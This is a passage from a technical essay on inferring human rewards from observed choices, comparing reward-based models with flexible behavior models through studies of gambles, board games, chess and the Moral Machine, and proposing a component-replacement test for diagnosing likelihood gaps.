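If flexibility alone can produce a good fit, it helps to know how flexible a model is, and the number of parameters is a poor guide. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) instead fit the model to randomly generated data sets that satisfy only mild conditions, such as people preferring more money to less. *Restrictiveness* is the model's average error on these data sets divided by the average error of a naive baseline. It is zero for a model that can fit any of the data sets and one for a model that does no better than the baseline.

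Prospect theory's restrictiveness on binary lotteries is 0.28, meaning that with a handful of parameters it removes about 72 percent of the baseline's error on made-up behavior. Its completeness on the Zurich students' answers was higher, at 92 percent, but it could probably have achieved a good part of that whatever the students had answered. A soft-optimal model with a free reward for every state and action would have a restrictiveness of zero, so a good fit should not impress us.

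Einsiedler divides by a different quantity, the error of the single prediction rule that is on average farthest from random behavior, so her scores aren't comparable with the 0.28. She also separates what a theory's formula rules out from what the parameter values supported by earlier research rule out. In the theories she studies, the formulas exclude little conceivable behavior, and those parameter values exclude most of the rest. With those values, prospect theory and disappointment aversion are about equally restrictive, yet prospect theory predicts far better.

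Two equally restrictive theories can differ in how well they predict behavior, because accuracy also depends on whether people actually do the things a theory rules out. This is a problem for the argument that a gap reflects only lost flexibility.

### When data is scarce

The argument also depends on having plenty of data, because estimation error can make a flexible model predict worse than a simpler but false one until the dataset is large.

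In the two-context example, the reward-based model's permanent disadvantage was 0.063 nats per choice. Suppose there are 1,000 contexts, half of them like A and half like B, and the behavior model estimates a separate share for each one, with a little smoothing so that no share comes out as zero. By a standard large-sample approximation, each estimated number adds about 1/(2n) nats to the expected loss per choice, where n is the number of choices in the training data. Estimation then costs the behavior model about 500/n nats and the reward-based model almost nothing. Until n reaches roughly 8,000, the false model predicts better. (A network that discovered the two types of context would overtake it much sooner.)

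*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a similar relationship for sequences of actions. If the person's policy is one of N candidates, the error of behavior cloning is at most on the order of log N divided by the number of trajectories. On a map with 1,000 junctions and two exits at each, there are 2^1000 policies that never randomize, so log N is about 693. If the only candidates are policies that follow from 22 weights with ten possible values each, log N is at most 51. The larger set needs about 14 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that the person's policy is among the candidates, and restricting the candidates makes that less certain.

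Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour address that doubt for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They prove that the excess error of their inverse reinforcement learning method falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier results for such methods gave only 1/√n, so quadrupling the data now cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half. Excess error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions over whole trajectories, minus the lowest value that any allowed reward could achieve. The proof doesn't require the model to be correct or the data to cover every state.

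The squared error in the weights falls at the same rate. For correctly specified models in environments without chance, such as road maps, they also show that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. But the theorem measures the error in the weights by its effect on the fit, so it doesn't bound the error in combinations of weights that behavior leaves undetermined. And if the model is misspecified, the weights converge on those of the best-fitting wrong reward as the data grows.

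If the reward-based model has a short list of features, its estimation error should disappear fairly quickly as trips accumulate, so a gap that persists most likely comes from the restrictions.

Small errors in prediction can correspond to large errors in an unrestricted reward. Suppose people take some action once in 1,000 choices and the model's estimate is twice in 1,000. The loss rises by only 0.0003 nats, but the inferred reward advantage of that action changes by 0.69/β, because the construction uses the logarithm of the probability. An action that people almost never take has almost no influence on held-out log-likelihood, but a machine acting on the reward might consider it.

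### A restriction is also a claim

A gap is unsurprising by itself, because the reward-based model is less flexible, but it can still be informative. Restricting a model rules out certain behavior, and if people behave that way anyway, we learn that the restriction was wrong.

In a simple example from Liang, one version of expected utility theory has a single parameter for risk aversion. It assumes that people don't misjudge probabilities or treat gains and losses differently. Prospect theory allows both and predicts better from the same inputs. It is the more flexible theory, and the extra flexibility helped because people do seem to depart from expected utility in those ways.

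How much we learn from the gap depends on whether the failed assumption was meant literally. Nobody thinks that taxi drivers add up exactly 22 quantities. If adding one more feature closes the gap and leaves the other weights unchanged, the original list was incomplete and not much else was wrong. But the model does rely on the weights being the same for every destination, because that allows a trip to the airport to count as evidence about a trip to a hotel. If the gap closes only when each destination gets its own weights, the model no longer gives us a reason to treat them as lasting preferences.

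Cao and colleagues' work on several environments shows when such a claim has consequences. If we observe people in two environments that differ enough in where actions lead, and we require the same reward in both, then either no reward fits or exactly one does, up to a constant that affects no choice. Assuming a shared reward therefore removes the ambiguity about which reward fits, but that assumption can fail.

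The bus example needs three timetables to show this. Suppose that after the routes swap, the man takes the blue bus 73 percent of the time. Together with his earlier choices, this implies that he likes the market and doesn't care about the color of the bus. Later both buses go to the market, so he should take each of them half the time. Instead he takes the red one 73 percent of the time. No single reward fits his choices under all three timetables. With equal numbers of afternoons under each timetable, the best-fitting reward predicts his choices worse than a behavior model that takes the timetable as an input, by 0.023 nats per choice.

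Though small, that gap is evidence against the claim that the man has fixed preferences for buses and places, knows the timetable, and is equally careful every afternoon. It doesn't show which part is false. He may have become fond of red buses, or he may not have noticed that the blue one now goes to the market too.

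## Whether the planner or noise model is wrong

If the man at the bus stop simply hadn't seen the new timetable, the reward was right and the planner was wrong. We can't check, because we know what he wants only from his choices. Checking is easier in games, because the rules define winning and people who play presumably want to win. When a model built on that objective predicts badly, we can look for the fault in the planner or the noise model.

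### A right objective that fits badly

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, studied 4-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board until one of them has four in a line. Their data cover 10,874,547 games and almost 83 million moves by 1.2 million users, who played against a computer on a mobile app in their free time. They used five percent of the games as the test set.

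Their reward-based model assumes that the player wants to win but has limited foresight. It scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as unfinished lines of two or three pieces. It then expands the move that looks best, expands the opponent's best reply, and so on, discarding ("pruning") branches that score badly. The noise model combines random errors in the scores with lapses of attention, in which the player overlooks a random selection of features for a whole move. This model describes planning in much more detail than the soft-optimal formula does, and it had already held up in extensive earlier tests.

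The behavior model is a neural network whose only input is the same board, so neither model has more information. Kuperwajs and colleagues trained 25 networks of increasing size, until a larger one hardly helped. The largest has a loss of 1.87 nats per move and predicts 41.7 percent of moves correctly, compared with 2.17 nats and 34.9 percent for the search model. The gap of 0.30 nats means that the network gives a typical human move about 35 percent more probability than the search model does.

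The search model still predicts moves far better than chance. The data contain seven or eight moves per game, so a player usually has around 30 empty squares to choose from, and random guessing would give a log loss of about 3.4 nats per move. The search model's improvement over random guessing is roughly 80 percent as large as the network's.

The search model's top move differed from the human's in 2.7 million test positions, but examining these failures directly was of little use. Most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, and many of the human moves were slips, such as overlooking an immediate win, that the network couldn't predict either. Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore ranked positions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the search model's. They inspected the positions with the largest divergence by hand and made three cumulative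 changes to the search model.

They first let the model favor corners on the opening move. Players often start in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. This helped only slightly, by about 0.004 nats per move, judging from the reported test statistics.

The next change added a weight on immediate threats. The original model often built up its own position elsewhere instead of blocking an opponent who was about to win, a mistake that people don't make systematically. It scored the blocking move so low that it pruned the move before searching far enough ahead to find the loss. The added weight keeps the move in the search. With both changes, the model improves on the original by 0.031 nats per move, about a tenth of the gap.

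The last change added "phantom features", such as three in a row at the edge of the board with no room for a fourth piece. Players sometimes seemed to build and block these anyway. But the model predicted held-out moves slightly worse with phantom features, so there is no evidence that people use them, at least in this form.

One objection is that the players, who are on their phones, may want other things besides winning, such as finishing quickly or trying an odd opening. The corner bias is consistent with this, because its repair adds value to corner squares, and the predictions are the same whether we call that value a habit or a small reward. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the defensive repair, which doesn't require a reward for blocking. Anyone who wants to win has to block a line of three, so the winning objective already explains the move once the planner notices the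 threat.

The remaining 0.27 nats could still come partly from other motives, or from differences between players, which the search model ignores by using one set of weights for everyone. But the largest fault anyone has found so far was in the search, and the objective was accurate enough to predict the correction.

### Chess engines and human players

Chess engines have the objective of winning and a planner far better than any person's, so they predict human moves poorly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compares two engines, Stockfish and Leela, with Maia, a set of neural networks trained to predict human moves. Each Maia network learned from players in one band of Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill. Almost every Maia network predicted human moves better than every version of Leela, whether the human played the best move or blundered. Maia's lead was also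 about as large on obvious moves as on less obvious ones. Blunders alone therefore don't explain the engines' poor predictions, since people also choose differently from engines when they play well.

Later networks predict people better still. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate networks with one that adjusts to the players' ratings, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which also receives the full history of the game. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared these systems on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Maia guessed 51.6 percent of the moves, Maia-2 52.0 percent and Allie 55.7 percent. Their own network, Maia-3, guessed 57.1 percent. (Chess researchers usually report the share of correct guesses, so the differences are hard to convert into nats.)

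Monroe and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games that an engine had played against itself, which made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. Since the same design can both predict people and play well, engines seem to predict people badly because they learn from different games and for a different purpose, not because they lack flexibility.

It would be wrong to conclude that the winning objective is useless for prediction. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined it with a network that imitates people. Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitating network gives to move a, and Q(a) the value of the move for winning. One version of their method chooses the policy π that maximizes

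Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ),

where λ sets the penalty for departing from human habits. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

If τ gives every move the same probability, this is the soft-optimal formula with β = 1/λ. So the method keeps the standard model's objective but replaces its crude assumption that equally bad mistakes are equally likely. Jacob and colleagues used this version for Diplomacy, a board game with simultaneous moves. For chess and Go, they used a standard tree search that makes a similar trade-off, with the divergence taken in the other direction. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each method predicted correctly.

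| Players | Imitating network alone | With search, best setting | With search, most weight on winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Moderate search improves the predictions, but too much makes them worse than no search. In chess, the benefit grows with the players' rating, as we would expect if stronger players plan more deeply. Search also improved the predicted probabilities of human moves after some further processing. With some settings, it beat the imitating network in over 90 percent of games and still predicted human moves better than the network did. The objective therefore added information about people that the network had missed.

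Newer networks may have learned most of this from the games. Search raises Allie's accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, and Maia-3 beats both figures without search. These results are only roughly comparable with those of Jacob and colleagues, because the search methods and test positions differ. Some work still combines networks with search. *Matilda* (2026) uses Maia-3 to guide an engine's search, aiming to model strong players and individual styles.

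Two players who both want to win can evidently differ quite a lot in how they play. *Matilda* reports that adapting a Maia network to one player improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a successor that needs only about 20 games.

A chess player with five seconds left presumably wants to win as much as before but has less time to work out how, so the clock matters too. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) presents a network that also receives information about time. It beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players are nearly out of time. Shuffling the time information removes 4.3 of those 4.92 points. Maia-3's training data left out positions with the clock that low, so the lead doesn't cleanly measure how much knowing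 the time helps, but the shuffling test shows that the network relies on the time information.

### A wrong reward that fits well

A model can also have the wrong reward and the better score. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days in order to achieve an important goal on day 100. Suppose one model has a reward for the boring work itself and none for the goal. It gives probability 0.99 to each of the boring days and 0.01 to the act that achieves the goal. Its log-likelihood is

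99 log 0.99 + log 0.01 = −0.995 − 4.605 = −5.60 nats.

A rival model has the right goal and assigns probability p to each of the 100 actions, so its log-likelihood is 100 log p. This is lower than the other model's log-likelihood if p is below about 0.946.

A small error in the planner can be enough to make a model with the right goal lose the comparison. Suppose its planner looks only 90 days ahead. During the first ten days, the goal is beyond that horizon, so the planner assigns boring work no more value than a day off, and the model gives the work a probability of at most 0.5. Those ten days add at least 10 log 2 = 6.93 nats to the model's log loss, so it loses even if it predicts the other 90 days with certainty. Data from a thousand people doing the same thing would only confirm the result.

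The two rewards lead to very different advice. If a shortcut to the goal appeared on day 50, a machine with the wrong reward would predict that the person would ignore it. It might also give the person more boring work, on the assumption that they like it.

Real data may have enough detail for a model with the right goal to predict behavior better than one with the wrong goal. For example, somebody who studies for an exam chooses different books from somebody who just likes studying. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but point to language modeling, where models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on the tree structure that linguists describe. The structure mattered mainly in uncommon cases, so getting it right added little to the average score.

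They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can either wait or work, and working lowers her total reward by 1. Finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with the delay. A perfect planner would work on the first day if R were large enough to justify the work, and otherwise would never work. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

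Steinhardt and Evans inferred R with two models. One assumes that Alice is soft-optimal with an unknown amount of noise. The other also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a delay matters much more when the alternative is immediate. A hyperbolic discounter may care about the paper and still put it off every morning, because effort today seems worse than the same effort tomorrow.

After six days, the soft-optimal model assigns a very high probability to the hypothesis that Alice doesn't think the paper is worth the work. This conclusion is false, but it predicts her behavior well for eight days out of nine, because someone who didn't care would also keep waiting. When she finally does the work, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. The model that allows for discounting never assigns a high probability to her not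 caring.

### How far a small modeling error can move the reward

In both of these examples the planner is wrong in an obvious way. Errors too small to notice could also ruin the inferred reward, which would be more worrying. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that this can happen, and that further assumptions rule it out. They measure modeling error as the divergence between people's true choice probabilities and those the model would assign given the same reward, and reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

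Their negative result applies to settings with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed human model, any data set and any divergence, however small, there is a possible human who differs from the model by less than that divergence in every state and under every reward, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in this human's inferred reward is more than half of the largest error possible.

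An example in the paper's appendix illustrates this. A woman picks a number between 0 and 1. Her reward has one parameter, θ, which is the number she would most like to pick. She picks a number close to 1, so the soft-optimal model infers a high θ. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick a number within a tiny window around the one she picked. Then her choice is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, this affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, and the divergence is only about 0.01 nats.

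Hong and colleagues don't think this is likely in practice, because the quirk has to fall on precisely the actions that someone happened to record. Their positive result rules out such cases with two assumptions. One is that the data would identify a single best reward if we had the right human model, which sets aside the ambiguity described in the previous section. The other is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not bring vanilla back. Under these assumptions,

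average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The divergence here is an average over the states people actually visit, evaluated at the true reward. Halving it halves the bound.

The constant c can greatly change how much error a given divergence allows. For a choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1−p), where p is the probability of one option. If the possible rewards never push p beyond 90 percent, c is 0.09, and a divergence of 0.01 nats allows an error of up to 0.47 in the reward advantage. If they can push p to 99 percent, the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.42, because when people almost always do the same thing, their behavior contains little information about how strongly they prefer it.

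Hong and colleagues also give upper bounds on the divergence for two biases, false beliefs about where actions lead and excessive discounting of the future. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. For example, with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a total error of 0.01 in the believed probabilities gives a bound of 8 nats per choice. A model that assigns equal probability to all four actions has a divergence of at most 1.39 nats per choice.

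The simulations were more reassuring than these bounds. In one set, a simulated person crosses a grid with lava on it and can either stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue to a goal of unknown higher value. Moves go astray 30 percent of the time. Some simulated people underestimate that risk, and others discount the future too steeply. In another set, simulated pilots try to land a spacecraft on a pad whose position is the unknown reward parameter. The pilots misjudge their engines or are still learning. In all these cases, reward errors were small when divergences were small.

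For a test with real people, Hong and colleagues had ten volunteers play the landing game, and many crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the volunteers and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the assumed human model step by step from a near-perfect pilot toward this network, and the reward error fell as they did so. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one parameter, and each step moved the assumed model directly toward the true policy. Researchers who improve a model by trial and error can't be sure that each change brings it closer to the truth.

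### Better predictions and worse inferences

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested what happens when researchers assume the wrong kind of error. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, loss-averse or biased in other ways, and inferred their rewards with the standard soft-optimal model. The inference was sometimes worse than keeping the initial guess, because the model assigned high probability to the wrong reward. In one simulated grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away to notice. Under the soft-optimal model, this choice implies that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

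Modeling the right kind of bias often made inference much better, even when its strength was wrong. Modeling the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting in place of a fixed horizon, still worked better than using the soft-optimal model.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their rewards than perfect planners, provided the model accounts for the bias. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, a driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, so a model could predict him very well with any of them. Watching him lowers the uncertainty about the reward from 1.386 nats to 1.383. A driver who plans only three steps ahead sometimes swerves off the road to overtake, depending on how much he values speed, and watching him lowers the uncertainty to 0.690 nats.

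Fitting the noise level can limit the damage. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated β from tasks with known rewards, then used that value to infer rewards elsewhere. This improved inference even for simulated people with systematic biases that no β can reproduce. Overestimating β did the most harm. If someone makes a choice two units of reward worse than the best option, the model assigns that choice a probability of at most exp(−2β) under the true reward. That is 0.37 when β is 0.5 and less than 0.0001 when β is 5, so a model with a high β will reject the true reward because of one such mistake. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for the misspecified model, and this high value may explain part of its poor performance.

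So far, a better human model has generally led to a better reward, but *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) found an exception. It used an existing experiment in which sixty people crossed a grid of colored tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colors was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible rewards. One group only tried to score points. The other also knew that a learner would study their route, and often took detours to show which colors were safe.

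A robot can interpret these routes *literally*, as attempts to score points, or *pedagogically*, as attempts to teach. The pedagogic model predicted the teaching group better, but a robot that used it inferred the reward slightly less accurately than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't significant. A mixture of the two models predicted the teaching group far better than either alone, but the robot was no better at inferring the reward with it.

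One reason is that some teachers didn't really teach. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of them. Another of Milli and Dragan's examples shows how a robot can misread the others. The robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. When walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was just walking. However, simulated teachers who were only partly pedagogic reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy by just ten percentage points, so Milli and Dragan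 think that people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

They also give a small numerical example in which the better predictor is worse for inference. In words, a person has a goal on the left or the right, and we see them walk left, walk right or wait. Three people have the goal on the left, and one of them waits. Six have it on the right, and two of them wait. Nobody walks the wrong way. Model 1 assumes that people wait a third of the time, whatever their goal. Model 2 assumes the same for people with the goal on the left, but wrongly assumes that people with the goal on the right wait two thirds of the time.

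Model 1 predicts behavior better, by 0.15 nats per person. But if the robot considers both goals equally likely at the start, model 1 leaves it undecided about anyone who waits. Model 2 leads it to guess right with probability two thirds, and two of the three people who waited did have the goal on the right. The probability of getting all nine goals right is 0.125 with model 1 and 0.148 with model 2. (The paper prints a lower figure for model 2 because of a wrong exponent, but the conclusion holds.)

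In this example, model 2's mistake about people happens to cancel the robot's mistake about how common each goal is. With the correct starting odds of one to two, model 1 would be better on both counts. But even without such a coincidence, a model can gain a lot of likelihood from behavior that is the same whatever people want, such as opening in the upper left corner, and still be wrong about the few actions that reveal the reward.

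If every assumed planner is wrong, one option is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. They simulated people with several biases, inferred their rewards, and measured how much true reward an agent would get by planning perfectly for the inferred reward. On average, the agent got 67 percent of the maximum when the network had learned to imitate a perfect planner, 80 percent when it had learned to imitate a soft-optimal one, and 90 percent when it had learned from the simulated people on tasks with known rewards. A version without known rewards, which started from a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and reward together, reached 86 percent.

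Without that starting point, the agent earned less than 3 percent of the maximum. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behavior alone can't separate a planner from a reward.

The flexible, learned planners also did worse on simulated people who really were optimal, recovering about 87 percent of the reward, compared with 98 percent for an exact soft-optimal planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic for people who are far from optimal, because the exact planner averaged only 72 percent across all the simulated people.

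### From the size of a gap to the size of a reward error

Hong and colleagues' result does not directly turn a likelihood gap into a limit on the reward error, because their divergence is evaluated at the true reward, whereas the gap is measured after the reward has been fitted to the data.

In the two-context example, suppose people value option 1 equally in both contexts, with a reward advantage of 2.20, but choose less carefully in B. Our model wrongly fixes β at 1 but allows a separate reward in each context. With the true reward, it predicts a 90 percent share for option 1 in B, where the real share is 60 percent. The divergence is 0.31 nats in B, or 0.16 averaged over the two contexts. After fitting, the model predicts B exactly, so the gap is zero, but the reward advantage it infers in B is too low by 1.79. Fitting has turned the error in the noise model into an error in the reward,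 which held-out likelihood can't detect.

So the size of the gap doesn't limit how large or small the reward error can be. In 4-in-a-row, a model with roughly the right objective trails the network by 0.30 nats per move. In the 99-day example, a network that had learned the whole pattern would have a loss close to zero, so the model with entirely the wrong reward would trail it by only 0.056 nats per day, less than a fifth of the 4-in-a-row gap.

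Given unlimited test data, the divergence at the true reward is at least as large as the gap, because fitting the reward can only lower the model's loss and the behavior model can't do better than the true probabilities. A large gap therefore means the assumed planner and noise model would predict badly even with the true reward. In that case, the bound of Hong and colleagues permits large reward errors. With two options and choice probabilities between 10% and 90%, a divergence of 0.30 nats allows an error of 2.6 in the reward advantage, which is enough to reverse a preference of 2.20.

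Researchers need to measure the divergence at a reward they already know to get an upper limit on the reward error. They can pay people a fixed amount per point, as in the tile experiment, or ask them to pursue a stated goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. The limit carries over to other tasks only if people plan and err in the same way when researchers haven't set the reward. Even a small error in the reward parameters may matter, because Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments a slight disagreement between two rewards leads to very different outcomes.

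## When the gap counts against the reward

We can learn more about whether the reward is wrong from how the likelihood gap changes as we repair the model than from the gap's size, which doesn't settle the question. If the reward is wrong, the gap should shrink when we let the reward vary, and part of it should remain when we keep the old reward and let only the planner or the noise model vary. The two-context example didn't meet the second condition because the noise and belief repairs closed the whole gap without changing the reward. Changing one number in the example rules out the noise repair.

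### A choice rate below one half

Suppose people still choose option 1 in 90 percent of cases in context A but only 40 percent in context B. A model with one reward advantage and one β for both contexts predicts 65 percent in each, and its predictions are worse than the behavior model's by 0.148 nats per choice.

| What may differ between contexts | Predicted share in A | Predicted share in B | Remaining gap |
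|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 65% | 0.148 |
| The noise level β | 90% | 50% | 0.010 |
| The reward | 90% | 40% | 0 |

The inferred reward can explain the choices in A only if it is higher for option 1. If the reward is the same in B, lowering β there, as the noise repair does, brings the predicted share choosing option 1 down toward 50 percent, but no positive β takes it below that.

The noise repair still closes 93 percent of the gap, but the remaining 0.010 nats persists and is easy to detect. That figure is an average over both contexts, so in B alone the gap is 0.020 nats per choice. After 200 choices in B, the expected total is 4 nats, which makes the data about 56 times more probable under the true rate than under a coin flip. Anyone who looked only at the share of the gap closed would probably blame the noise.

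The same argument excludes random guessing and any other noise under which people take the better option at least as often as the worse one, but not noise that favors a particular option. Perhaps option 2 is the default on a form in context B, and people tend to leave it ticked. In the formula that Jacob and colleagues used for Diplomacy, a habit that favors option 2 by 13.5 to 1 would produce exactly 40 percent with the reward unchanged.

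### Replacing one component at a time

With real data we can make the same comparison by putting a flexible component in place of each rigid one. This *replacement test* has five steps:

1. Fit the reward-based model and the behavior model to the same training data, with the same inputs, and measure the gap on held-out data.
2. Replace one component with a flexible version. For the reward, this might be a neural network that learns the value of each outcome. For the noise model, it might be a β that varies with time pressure.
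3. Refit the whole model, because the other parameters may have been compensating for the component we removed.
4. Measure the gap again on the held-out data, and record how much of it has closed.
5. Put the original component back and do the same with the next one, then try the replacements in combination.

The replacements need some constraints, because an unrestricted reward or planner would close the gap whatever caused it. A useful replacement learns the shape of a component from the data but keeps that shape the same across many situations. For example, it could assign any value to 20 dollars, as long as it used that value in every choice.

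In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues applied this idea to choices between two gambles. They collected decisions on 9,831 choice problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set, and paid participants according to one of their choices. They fitted each model to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others.

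Their starting point was expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

Σ u(x)p,

where x is a payoff, p its probability and u(x) its utility. Economists usually choose a formula for u and fit one or two parameters. Peterson and colleagues had a neural network learn the whole curve. It looked much like the curves theorists had proposed, with each extra dollar worth less than the one before, but it predicted choices better than any of them.

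They next replaced p with π(p), a second learned curve for the distorted probabilities of prospect theory. The behavior model, at the other extreme, was a network that took both gambles and returned a choice probability without having to assign either gamble a value of its own. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems in which a model favors the gamble that most people chose.

| Model | What the data determine | Accuracy |
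|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | One utility curve | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | One utility curve and one probability curve | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Everything | 84.81% |

Peterson and colleagues mainly compare squared errors, but accuracy is useful here because adjusting β can't change it unless the fitted values also change. Given the values of two gambles, every positive β favors the same one.

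With the best single utility curve, expected utility predicts 3.4 points worse than the unconstrained network. Adding the probability curve closes about a quarter of that gap. So most of the gap remains even if we allow any fixed value for each sum of money and any fixed distortion of the odds.

To find the rest, Peterson and colleagues let the utility of a payoff depend on other payoffs. Predictions barely improved when these came only from the same gamble, but improved markedly when they could also come from the other gamble. The mixture of theories is a simpler version of this second model. It has one utility curve that treats gains and losses symmetrically and another that gives losses more weight, and a network combines them in a way that depends on both gambles. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts a fixed rate of mistakes.

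These results count against the assumption that a sum of money has the same value to people whatever else is on offer. They don't show that people's values change from one problem to the next. Peterson and colleagues built the mixture on the hypothesis that people use different strategies for different problems, which would be a fact about the planner. The formula switches between utility curves in the same way whether people's values change or their strategies do.

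Noise may also explain some of what the flexible models learned. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues compared the online choices with an earlier set from laboratories. When one gamble was at least as likely as the other to reach any given payoff, laboratory participants nearly always took it, while online participants took it less reliably. A network trained on the laboratory choices had a squared error of 2.77 (multiplied by 100) on the online test problems. The researchers then added two noise parameters to the network's predictions. One assumes that 27.6 percent of online participants guess, and the other shrinks the log-odds for everyone else to 62 percent of their original size. This reduced the error to 1.53, closing more than half of the gap to networks trained on the online choices.

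With those parameters, 98 percent of people choose a gamble in the laboratory, but only 80 percent choose it online. If we kept β at its laboratory level and let the utilities vary instead, the gamble's advantage would appear to fall from 3.89 to 1.41, because the flexible reward would be fitting the guesses of inattentive participants. But this noise can't turn a majority for a gamble into a majority against it, for the same reason that no positive β explains the 40 percent in context B.

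### Finding the errors worth explaining

A replacement test requires some idea of what to replace. The *residuals*, the differences between a model's predictions and what people did, can suggest one, but the largest residuals are often misleading because they can be mostly sampling error. If 100 people face each of 10,000 dilemmas, and opinion is evenly split on all of them, the observed share choosing one option will differ from 50 percent by about 20 points in the worst case through chance alone.

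Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the theory with the predictions of a neural network instead of with the data. Let f be the true share of people who choose an option, y the observed share and g the theory's prediction. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent of the situation, then on average

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ².

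We want to find the theory's real error, (f − g)², but σ² obscures it. If the network's prediction is close enough to f, its difference from g is a better guide to that error than the difference between y and g. Kuperwajs and colleagues used the same idea when they ranked 4-in-a-row positions by how much their network and search model diverged.

Nobody can observe how close the network is to f. Agrawal and colleagues start trusting the network once it predicts held-out choices better than the theory does. That rule is sensible when few people face each situation, but when many do, the observed share of people choosing an option can be a better estimate of f. With 10,000 answers to one dilemma, that share's standard error is at most half a percentage point, and a network may well be further off.

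Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare. Their theory gives each kind of character a value, adds up the values on each side, and subtracts penalties if saving that side requires the car to swerve or if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. A soft-optimal formula turns the two totals into choice probabilities. The theory has 22 parameters, and the network has over 3,000. The theory predicted better when data was scarce, but the network overtook it once there was enough data.

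In the dilemma with the largest raw residual, a car is heading toward a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the records, more than 99 percent of 649 participants let it hit the people. The theory strongly predicted the opposite, and the network's prediction was fairly close to the theory's. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to noise. It is too large for ordinary sampling error with 649 people, so the records may be faulty. In either case, the discrepancy would be a poor reason to add a preference for cats to the theory.

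Agrawal and colleagues compared the theory with the network and, as a result, added principles for cases in which the two groups differ in a trait such as age or sex. This closed much of the gap. They also identified three narrower effects, which they call criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility, and confirmed them in separate preregistered experiments.

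The added principles change the value of saving each side, so they are a repair to the reward. That interpretation is fairly convincing because the planner matters little in the Moral Machine. The choice has only one step and the screen shows who will die, so people are unlikely to have false beliefs about where an action leads. They may still overlook some of the characters.

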